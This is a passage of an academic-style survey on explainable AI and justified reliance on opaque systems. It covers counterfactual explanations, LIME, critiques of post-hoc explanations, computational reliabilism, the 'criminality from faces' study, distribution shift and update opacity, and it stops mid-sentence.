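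Suppose the bank's system approves a loan if income minus one and a half times existing debt is at least £30,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 has a total of only £15,000. An income of £45,000 would be enough, as would having no debt. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £4,000, the change in income has a distance of 1.5 and the change in debt a distance of 2.5, so the search returns the income explanation. If debts typically vary by £8,000, the debt change has a distance of only 1.25, and the search returns the debt explanation instead, though both explanations are true. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because a single one may concern something the applicant cannot change.

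A search for counterfactuals can produce impossible values if it measures distance poorly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 or 1. Their first search produced values such as 0.3 for race. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. Adjusting the distance measure for how much each variable varies brought the grades back into a sensible range. For Black students, the counterfactuals changed race, which showed that race affected their predicted grades. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

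A counterfactual is easier to check than a LIME explanation. The bank can run the altered application through its system, and if the system approves it, the explanation is exactly true for that pair of cases. But it covers only those two cases and does not give the rule that connects them. The applicant needs no access to the system, but whoever searches for the counterfactual often has some. Wachter and colleagues used a standard training algorithm that relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Calculating gradients normally requires the model's parameters, although a slower search could use queries alone.

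### The charge of rationalisation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the system perfectly, people could use it instead of the system. If it agrees with the system 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users do not know when. She concludes that important decisions call for interpretable models. She cites a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS tool.

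Imperfect agreement with a system does not by itself make an explanation untrustworthy. Doctors use blood tests with known error rates, and an explanation of one output does not have to reproduce the whole system. Rudin argues more convincingly that an explanation can match a system's outputs and still misdescribe how it reaches them. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A substitute model that uses race could predict the system's outputs fairly well, and would yield the explanation that the system predicted reoffending because the person is Black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with other inputs.

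An explanation can also leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, so neither explains why the classifier would choose one label over the other.

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and colleagues (2021) make a similar case about medicine in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They object that a post-hoc rationale may have no causal connection to the output. They call its apparent benefit "fool's gold" because it leaves doctors with a false impression of understanding.

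Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates this objection as an argument with three premises. The first is that explanation models compute a different function from the original system, and the second is that they match its outputs imperfectly. The third is that a model with both features probably does not provide significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The first two do not apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked on the system itself, since no substitute model is involved.

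He rejects the third premise because scientific models often have both features. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like this, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate, but students still understand gases better after learning the simpler law. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. These assumptions are far from true, but they help to isolate how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. Páez similarly argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that understanding an opaque model does not require a completely true account of it.

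Fleisher excuses only some falsehoods. He lists three things that idealisations do, and doing any of them is some evidence that a misrepresentation is an idealisation rather than a mere distortion. Idealisations make a model simple enough to understand. They flag factors that make no relevant difference by giving them obviously false values, such as zero attraction between molecules. And they leave out some real causes to bring out a pattern of interest. The model must also succeed by ordinary scientific standards, such as predicting well.

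By these standards, the potassium line is acceptable for small changes around 5.0. It treats a curve as straight, but it gets the direction and approximate size of the effect right. The race explanation is simple and predicts well, but it is not acceptable because it cites race as a cause of the prediction when it isn't one. Changing the person's recorded race while keeping age and criminal history the same would not change the prediction. Fleisher's reply therefore allows an explanation to omit or simplify causes, but not to invent them.

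Fleisher's comparison is least convincing on flagging. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so they aren't misled when the gas law sets that attraction to zero. A doctor who sees a list of six symptoms from LIME cannot tell whether a missing symptom had no influence or ranked seventh. The list would need to include this information to play the role Fleisher gives it.

Fleisher's defence is also one of principle. He admits that current methods often disagree with each other and that some are easy to manipulate, so good explanations may be fairly rare in practice. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, go further and argue that explanations which do not replicate a system's reasoning can still improve clinicians' understanding of how it behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their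 decisions. The claim about accuracy needs experimental evidence, because people can understand a system better without making better decisions.

### What justifies belief in the explainer

An idealised explanation is useful only to someone with reason to think that it fits the system. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that this creates a regress. If an opaque system A classifies skin cancers, an explainer P might relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to diagnoses such as melanoma. A doctor who accepts P believes that these relations produce A's results. But the doctor has only an appealing heat map or decision tree, and P may have ignored important variables. To be justified in believing that P makes A transparent, the doctor would first need P to be transparent. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the explainer only moves the problem from A to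 P. If a second explainer made P transparent, that explainer would need to be transparent too, and so on without end.

This argument conflates what P is with whether P matches A, both of which the doctor might want to know. For LIME's potassium line, the doctor can easily find out what P is, since anyone can read the formula. A readable line can still fit badly, but the regress works only if checking the match requires another explainer, and it does not, because people can test the match.

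The simplest test is to compare P and A on new cases. At a potassium level of 5.2, the system's score is 38.8 and the line's is about 40.5. Researchers can also try P on models they already understand. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words. They also deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label the animals by the snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible factor, and afterwards 25 did.

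So it is possible to validate P without a further explainer, which stops the regress. But the grounds for believing P are then its test results, and Durán and Jongsma recommend the same kind of grounds for believing A. If a good record can justify believing P, a defender of transparency cannot insist that only seeing the workings could justify believing A. A hospital might reasonably prefer to spend all its effort on testing A.

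An explanation can still be useful because it may reveal which tests of a system are missing. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with religion. A second test, on religious and atheist websites, confirmed the problem, with an accuracy of only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but better on the websites, at 69.0%.

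Durán and Jongsma suggest that transparency can serve as one more indicator of reliability. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their own account does not require transparency.

Explainers are harder to validate on the systems that most need explaining, because nobody has a list of correct explanations to check against for a deep network with millions of interacting values. An explainer's success on models that use ten words is weak evidence that it will work on such a network.

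### Requiring explanations to be consistent

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking explanations for consistency when nobody knows the correct one. Their first criterion, explanatory robustness (ER), compares explanations from different methods, and their second, explanation method robustness (EMR), compares a single method's explanations of different cases. Each criterion has two parts. In the table, z₁ and z₂ are cases, each an input and its output, and E and F are the explanations from two methods, converted to a common format. d is the difference between two explanations, d′ is the difference between two cases, and the Greek letters are thresholds that depend on the context.

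| Criterion | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | d(E(z₁), F(z₁)) < ε | Different methods explain the same case similarly |
| ER-2 | If d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(E(z₁), F(z₂)) > η | Different methods do not agree across very different cases |
| EMR-1 | If d′(z₁, z₂) < α, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ | One method explains similar cases similarly |
| EMR-2 | If d′(z₁, z₂) > β, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > κ | One method explains very different cases differently |

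ER-2 and EMR-2 are meant to catch methods that give much the same explanation whatever the case. Since very different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer weaker versions, which require only that such cases be unlikely to get the same explanation. Other versions compare whole models instead of single cases.

Popular methods have failed these conditions. In one study that Schuster and Boge describe, researchers produced saliency maps for trained networks and for untrained ones with random parameters. Most of the methods gave strikingly similar maps for both. An untrained network has learned nothing, so these maps cannot have shown what the trained network had learned, and the methods fail the whole-model version of EMR-2. Other researchers shifted all the input data by a constant amount and found that several kinds of saliency map changed although the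 predictions did not, which violates EMR-1. LIME's explanation of a single case can also vary between runs because LIME samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

Some studies have found that LIME rarely agrees with SHAP, a method that divides an output among the input features using a formula from game theory. Such disagreement violates ER-1, but it does not always mean that one of the methods is wrong. For the patient with a potassium level of 5.0, the line fitted between 4.0 and 6.0 has a slope of 40, and the line fitted between 3.0 and 5.0 has a slope of zero. Each is the best line for its range. Schuster and Boge apply ER only to methods with the same explanatory goal, and the potassium case suggests that the goal has to specify the range.

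Agreement does not prove that explanations are correct either. Schuster and Boge accept this, and regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy explanations. Suppose that every method reported its weights with the wrong sign, so that higher potassium appeared to lower the risk score. The differences between explanations would be the same, and all four conditions would still hold. A single query would expose the error, because raising the patient's potassium from 5.0 to 5.2 raises the system's score from 30 to 38.8.

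## How tested reliability can justify relying on an opaque system

A single query can show that an explanation is wrong, without anyone looking inside the system. Tests from outside can also give people reason to rely on the system. If the diagnostic system has been right about thousands of patients whose true condition doctors later established, the doctor seems to have good reason to follow it, even though nobody knows how it works. Most philosophers who think justified reliance does not require transparency argue from cases like this.

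### Justification from a reliable process

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations, which often involve far more steps than a person could check. Their principle, which they call computational reliabilism, is that when a person believes a proposition as a result of a reliable computer simulation, that belief is justified. The principle does not require anyone to follow the steps by which the simulation reached its result. If the principle is true, transparency is not necessary for justification.

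Someone still has to find out whether m is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world. A weather simulation that solved its equations perfectly would pass verification, but it could fail validation if the equations left out clouds.

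Robustness analysis, the second source, checks whether differently built models agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that grouped them into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model had 5 to 10% more of the population affected. The comparison supports the predicted timing of the epidemic better than its predicted size. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it seems.

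The other two sources are the history of a technique's successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. Climate scientists still rely on it heavily because they have too little data to validate some of their simulations.

Durán later extended the view to machine learning and strengthened it. Reliability was sufficient for justified belief under the 2018 principle, and his later definition makes it necessary as well. On that definition, nobody is justified in believing an unreliable algorithm's output, however well they understand the algorithm. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators".

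Few defenders of transparency would accept the rival definition that Durán attributes to them, that knowing how the algorithm reached an output is enough to justify believing it. If the pharmacy's network had a wrong weight, a nurse could trace every step correctly and still have no reason to believe the output. A more plausible version would also require the steps to be good grounds for the output, as when a doctor sees that a diagnosis of heart damage is based on a protein that damaged hearts release.

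Durán sorts the indicators into three types. Several of his examples concern BenevolentAI, a drug-search system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, validation, data handling, treatment of errors | Comparing a system's prognoses with the records of earlier patients |
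| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and established theory built into the system | BenevolentAI's use of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance by a community | The dispute over whether baricitinib was safe for patients with weak immune systems |

Durán says that these indicators confer reliability, but some are better understood as evidence of it. If two hospitals run identical copies of a program on similar patients, and scientists debate only one copy, the two remain equally reliable. The debate may give people reasons to think the program is reliable, or lead its developers to improve it, but it does not by itself change how often the outputs are true.

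Some indicators of reliability are internal to the algorithm. Durán uses BenevolentAI's knowledge graph, a map of the relations between drugs, genes and diseases, first as an example of transparency and later as an indicator of reliability. Verification can also require reading the code. So computational reliabilism still uses inspection, but it doesn't require anyone to trace how the algorithm produced a particular output before believing it.

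### Whether the user must have reasons

Suppose two doctors follow the same reliable system, one because she has read the report of its trials and the other because he likes the design of its screen. Both the 2018 principle and Durán's later definition imply that the two doctors are equally justified in believing its outputs. Many people will find this hard to accept because the second doctor, like BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, seems unjustified without evidence that the source of his beliefs is reliable.

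Durán and Formanek raise a related problem for ordinary process reliabilism. Because it does not require people to justify the methods they use, it cannot explain why scientists put so much effort into verification and validation. In their two-step solution, a researcher can first know something by relying on a reliable simulation that she has not justified. But if she believes that a verification procedure is reliable, she must give reasons for that belief. This second step brings back what they call the JJ-principle, that a method yields justified belief only if the method is itself justified.

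It is unclear what the second step applies to. If it is a condition on believing the output, the doctor who likes the screen is not justified, which seems right. But justification then depends on reasons that people have, so the view is no longer externalist in the usual epistemological sense. The view also faces a regress like the one Durán and Jongsma raised against explainers, because the reasons for trusting a verification procedure may depend on further procedures. Durán and Formanek say they cannot tell where this chain ends. It could end in ordinary observation, as when a surgeon finds the blocked artery that the system predicted.

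If the second step applies only to the further claim that the system is reliable, the view remains externalist. But then the doctor who likes the screen is justified in believing the output after all, and her colleague gains no extra justification for believing it by reading the trial report.

The more demanding reading is better for reliance. A doctor acts on a patient's behalf, and she is not justified in doing so just because she happened to pick a reliable system. She does not have to test the system herself, since she can depend on a hospital or regulator if she has reason to think it tests systems properly. Needing such a reason makes the view less clearly externalist, but she still does not need transparency, because she can read a test report without knowing how the system works. Durán and Jongsma think that a justified belief in a system's output is still not enough to justify treatment,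 because someone has to deliberate about which action is desirable.

### How much a clean record supports

A test record is finite, so it can only limit how often a system is likely to fail. Suppose that a system fails on each case with probability p, and that the cases are independent. The probability of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record becomes only 5% likely:

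(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Testing 300 cases without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, and testing 3,000 without a failure supports one below about 0.1%. As a check, a system that fails on exactly 1% of cases would complete 300 cases without a failure about 4.9% of the time. A single failure in 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

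This calculation does not depend on how the system works, so the same record supports the same bound for a short decision tree and a deep network. The method behind the bound sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time, but this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. Someone who already had strong reason to expect failures should be less reassured by a clean record.

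The calculation also depends on how the testers chose and scored the cases. Ten scans from each of 30 patients are not 300 independent cases, because a feature that causes an error in one scan will probably be present in the patient's other nine. If all the patients come from one hospital, the bound applies to patients like that hospital's. And if the testers score the system against a doctor's opinion instead of the patient's true condition, the bound is on how often the system disagrees with the doctor, who may be wrong.

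### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by comparing it with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, set out the argument in steps. Knowledge of drugs often consists of associations between a treatment and an effect, does not depend much on theory, and leaves the mechanism opaque. Machine learning shares these features. Randomised trials can still establish that a drug works, so they should be able to do the same for AI.

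London added that plausible theories can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials then showed that less drastic operations worked as well. He also described a blanket preference for simpler models as a "lethal prejudice". If a black box detects 95% of cases of a disease and an interpretable model detects 90%, choosing the interpretable model would mean missing 50 more cases among 1,000 patients with the disease.

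Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a preference for black boxes could also be lethal, because the benefits depend on how doctors and patients respond to the outputs. If doctors dismissed one in ten of the black box's correct warnings but none of the simpler model's, the black box would help 855 patients and the simpler model 900. A trial that includes the doctors could test whether they behave this way.

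One trial randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast-screening programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. According to Ratti and Zuchowski, early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and much less work for the staff who used AI. Because the trial tested a person and a system working together, it does not establish how the system would perform alone.

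Ratti and Zuchowski also point out that the three features shared by drugs and AI systems do not imply that trials will work. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs despite those features, but it has not yet shown this for AI. The comparison is therefore better as a plan for research than as a proof that relying on opaque systems can be justified.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a drug is a treatment, while an AI system makes decisions or helps people make them. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for example because it helped similar patients in trials. But she can explain following a tested system in the same way, by saying that it was right for 97% of similar patients. Buijsman allows that reliability may be what people value in a doctor's decisions too. The difference between a treatment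 and a decision matters more afterwards, because a doctor can see whether lithium is helping a patient and stop it if it isn't, but she may not find out for years that a diagnosis was wrong.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque systems to dogs and the people who use those systems to dog handlers. He distinguishes trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of nearby civilians, so its record of hits would be a poor reason for a commander who has to protect those civilians to rely on it.

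### Whether validation is enough for a clinician

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) contrasts two views of when a clinician is justified in using a black box's output. On the Validation View, she is justified if the device has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she is also offered a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced the output. Both views could be false. Justification might require validation together with something other than an explanation, in which case validation would not be sufficient and an explanation would not be necessary.

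Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together using the best evidence. In an example he takes from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above less drastic treatments. Holm thinks the patient lacks a central piece of information. He allows that validation may be enough for medical decisions where shared decision-making does not apply.

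He adds that a choice of treatment depends on values as well as facts. A patient might refuse the treatment with the best results because it would stop her from doing something she cares about, and even perfectly accurate predictions from the system could not settle this for her.

These are good reasons to reject the Validation View for choices of treatment, but weaker reasons to accept the Explanation View. The patient needs to know her chances of survival with each option, how each would affect her life, and whether the ranking reflects anything besides survival. She could learn this from trials and the system's documentation. A list of the scan features that raised a score might not help her. An explanation would be more useful if the recommendation depended on a mistake in her records, such as a family history of cancer that belonged to another patient. She could recognise the mistake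 at once, while a trial of thousands of other people would not reveal it.

Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What interpretability is for

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper in which Maya Krishnan doubts that opacity is the real problem. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it for the sake of something else, such as knowing whether an output is justified, preventing discrimination, or resolving a disagreement between a person and a system. If there are better ways to achieve these ends, a system's lack of interpretability need not matter.

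Testing can often show whether outputs are justified. To look for discrimination, a bank can compare its system's error rates for different groups and check who is missing from the training data. An interpretable model does not guarantee fairness, since one of its visible inputs may be a postcode that stands in for race. A hospital can review earlier cases in which the doctor and the system disagreed. If the system was right in 150 of 200 such cases, the doctor has some reason to defer to it the next time they disagree. But if an explanation showed that the system had mistaken a pacemaker wire for a lesion, she would have a better reason not to defer.

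The strength of Krishnan's argument therefore depends on how good the alternatives to interpretability are in each case. Interpretability is most useful when nobody knows what to test for, as with the classifier of religious posts that Ribeiro and colleagues found was relying on message headers. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similarly practical view, treating opacity in medical machine learning as a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working on new patients or make clinicians and machines worse at deciding together.

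Scott Robbins argues, more radically, that useful explanations would make machine learning redundant. To judge an explanation, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins thinks they could then write those considerations into an ordinary program. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision without being able to state the rules for making it. Most people can tell whether a driver braked for a good reason, even though nobody can write down everything a good driver does.

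### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main example against transparency is a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained classifiers to distinguish photographs of criminals from those of non-criminals. He argues that transparency would support believing the classifiers' outputs, while computational reliabilism shows that the classifiers are unreliable. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the original study with a reply to its critics.

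The study used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. The 1,126 photographs of non-criminals came from the internet. Of the 730 photographs of criminals, 330 came from official notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. The best classifier, a neural network, labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for about 61% of the photographs.

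The network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.9540, which Durán misreads as being right about 95% of the time. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher "criminal" score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal. It measures how well the network ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the score above which the network labels someone a criminal. For example, if two criminals score 0.9 and 0.8 and two non-criminals score 0.7 and 0.6, the ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. But if the network labels everyone above 0.5 a criminal, its accuracy is only 50%.

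Accuracy can also mislead when few people belong to one of the groups. Wu and Zhang calculated how their network would perform in the general population, assuming that 0.36% of people are criminals and that the network would label 89% of criminals and 7% of non-criminals as criminal. Out of 100,000 people, it would correctly label about 320 as criminal and wrongly label about 6,975, so only 4.39% of the people it labeled criminal would be criminals.

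This is a problem for Durán's definition of reliability. On the same assumptions, about 93% of all the network's outputs would be true, because most people are not criminals and it would label most of them correctly. The network would therefore give true outputs "most of the time", even though more than 95% of its "criminal" labels would be false. A reliabilist has to ask how reliable a system is for the particular kind of output someone is about to believe.

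Even these figures assume that the network would do as well on new photographs as it did in the study. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, see no good reason to think so. The photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources, so the network could have scored well by recognising the source, without learning anything about criminals' faces.

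As precautions, Wu and Zhang cropped the photographs to the face, evened out the brightness, and added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 76.88%. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%. This suggests that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. But it cannot show whether the network had learned about faces or about sources, because random labels are unrelated to either.

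An explanation helped expose the flaw. Wu and Zhang used a feature-selection method to find which parts of the face best separated the two groups, and it picked out areas around the mouth and eyes. By the averages in their table, the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller for criminals, and the upper lip was about 20% more curved. A slight smile widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip, so critics suggested the network was merely detecting smiles.

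Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, but found them "somewhat more relaxed". Wu and Zhang also disclosed that organisations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the non-criminals' photographs for their websites. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits. People probably try to look more approachable on a company's website, so the source of the photographs could explain the difference around the mouth.

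The explanation gave critics a specific hypothesis about what the network had learned, which the accuracy figure could not do. It was not enough by itself to reveal the problem, since Wu and Zhang had it first and took it for a discovery about criminals. It was also not necessary, because Bowyer and colleagues found the problem from the description of the data. Still, Durán concedes in a footnote that a post-hoc explanation might show that the algorithm had ignored scientifically important aspects of the photographs. This weakens his claim that transparency is of little help here.

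Durán also treats Wu and Zhang's appeal to the AUC as an appeal to the network's inner workings. But anyone can calculate an AUC from a system's scores and the correct labels, without access to the network. Durán himself counts accuracy and validation among his indicators of technical performance. So Wu and Zhang's study is an example of a bad reliability test. A better test would use the same kind of government portrait for both groups.

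Even that test would not settle what "criminal" means, a deeper problem that Durán also raises. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person, taken before they ever thought of committing a crime, after planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. An explanation of the network could not determine which of these photographs should count as "criminal", and until someone decides, a tester cannot score the network's answers as right or wrong.

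## Where evidence of reliability falls short

A hospital could avoid all of Wu and Zhang's mistakes and still be unsure how far to rely on its diagnostic system. Suppose it tests the system on 1,000 of its own randomly chosen patients, whose true conditions doctors have established independently, and the system correctly diagnoses 950 of them. This is a good test, but a doctor must decide whether to believe the system's output about one patient, perhaps a year later.

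### Which accuracy figure applies to this patient

The overall accuracy of 95% could conceal a large difference between two groups of patients:

| Patients | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Atypical | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The atypical patients, who might have several diseases at once, are a tenth of the total but account for 32 of the 50 errors. A doctor who has seen only the overall figure, and has no reason to think her patient unusual, can reasonably estimate a 95% chance that the output is right. If she then learns that the patient is atypical, this information is a defeater, which means it removes or weakens her justification, and her estimate should fall to 68%.

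That answer depends on what the doctor knows. Reliabilists hold that justification depends on how reliable the process actually is, so they have to say which cases count towards its reliability. Buijsman argues that they cannot count every possible input, because almost any machine-learning system would then be unreliable. In one test, image classifiers that recognised vehicles in ordinary positions got 97% of possible poses wrong, for example by mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people can surely be justified in believing such systems under normal conditions of use.

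The range cannot be arbitrarily narrow either. Adding two whole numbers instead of multiplying them gives the right answer for two times two, but nobody would call it a reliable method for that calculation. Buijsman therefore wants to set the range without regard to where the system does well. It should contain cases where the input resembles the actual input and the system gives, or should have given, a similar output. Grote, Genin and Sullivan add in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that, on this view, the range must be large enough that the system's success is not an accident.

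For the doctor, the relevant cases would be patients like hers whom the system diagnosed, or should have diagnosed, with the same heart condition. The right figure is then probably 68%, but only if having several diseases counts towards the similarity. Buijsman does not say exactly how to measure similarity or how wide a range of patients to include, and if the range is wide enough, the figure is 95% again.

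A narrower range also contains fewer test cases. With 100 atypical patients, the margin of error around 68% is about nine percentage points in either direction. If only ten of them have the same combination of diseases as the doctor's patient, their results will provide very little evidence of how reliable the system is for that patient.

Following whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the system, can lead to opposite choices depending on the range of patients considered. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that the comparison may differ for a whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level. If the doctor is right for 90% of patients in each group in the table, the system beats her overall but does much worse on atypical patients. Following the system for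 typical patients and the doctor for atypical ones would be 97.2% accurate, better than either alone.

The best reply to the range objection is to test the system on narrower groups of patients and publish the results for each group. This can be done without access to the system's workings, but someone has to think of the right groups, and the hospital may not suspect that a combination of diseases matters until the system has failed several patients who have it.

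### When the patients change

A test on randomly chosen patients supports a prediction about future patients only if both groups come from the same distribution, which roughly means the same mix of cases with the same relations between symptoms and diseases. Grote and colleagues explain that the statistical guarantees no longer hold when this condition fails, a problem called distribution shift.

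Overall accuracy can fall even if the system performs as before on each group. If a new housing development raises the share of atypical patients from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy drops from 95% to 86%. Hatherley describes other causes. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information reaches the system in a different format, or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to ask about a rare condition. The relation between symptoms and disease can also change, as it did when the COVID-19 virus mutated and some early symptoms stopped being good predictors.

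Sometimes the shift happens between the laboratory and the clinic. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes how Google used well-lit, perfectly centred photographs to train a system to detect diabetic eye disease. The system was about 90% accurate, but in clinics many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and it often did badly or could not read them at all. It became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

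A reliabilist can answer that people should keep testing. Theunissen and Browning agree that validation is an ongoing process. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals adopted a tool from the company Epic to predict which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had changed, and continuing to use the tool without an independent test was much harder to defend.

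Continued testing is slow when outcomes take years to appear. If doctors learn only after five years whether a prediction was right, they cannot measure this year's accuracy until then. In the meantime, engineers can compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when they diverge. This monitoring would detect an influx of older patients, but it could miss that a symptom no longer indicated the same disease if the symptom was as common as before.

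### When the system changes

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the system on newer data, but this creates another problem. A doctor might enter a patient's details and get one diagnosis, then, after an update, enter the same details for a second patient who is alike in every relevant respect and get a different one. Hatherley calls this problem *update opacity*, meaning that even experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output for the same input than the previous version did.

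It is tempting to assume that the newer version is right. Suppose the hospital runs both versions on 1,000 new patients, to answer a yes-or-no question about heart disease:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

The update raises accuracy from 95% to 96%. But the old and new versions disagree about 70 patients, and the new one is right about only 40 of them, or 57%. So when the doctor notices that an answer has changed, the improvement in overall accuracy gives her little reason to prefer the new answer.

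Developers can try to make updates less disruptive. A compatibility score, which Hatherley takes from work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 920 out of 950, or 96.8%. High compatibility preserves what users have learned about when to rely on the system. But Bansal and colleagues found that requiring compatibility tends to reduce the gain in accuracy. They also found that updates could sharply reduce the accuracy of people and systems working together until the users adjusted.

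Human experts also change their minds, and their colleagues often don't know why. Hatherley considers the objection that it is a double standard to worry more about changes in AI models. He replies that people can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter a model's outputs dramatically, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. The first reply is weaker if a system can explain itself, but most explanation methods describe only the current version. Explaining the change would require building a method that compares the old and new versions, and its explanations could be as inaccurate as any other post-hoc explanation.

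*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that advises whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After new scanner software changes the incoming images, the developer retrains the system. Its average performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after an unforeseen change that affects its compliance, or after a change of purpose. This update meets neither condition, so the developer could release it without a new assessment, and doctors might not learn that the system's behaviour had changed.

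Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers tell users about an update when

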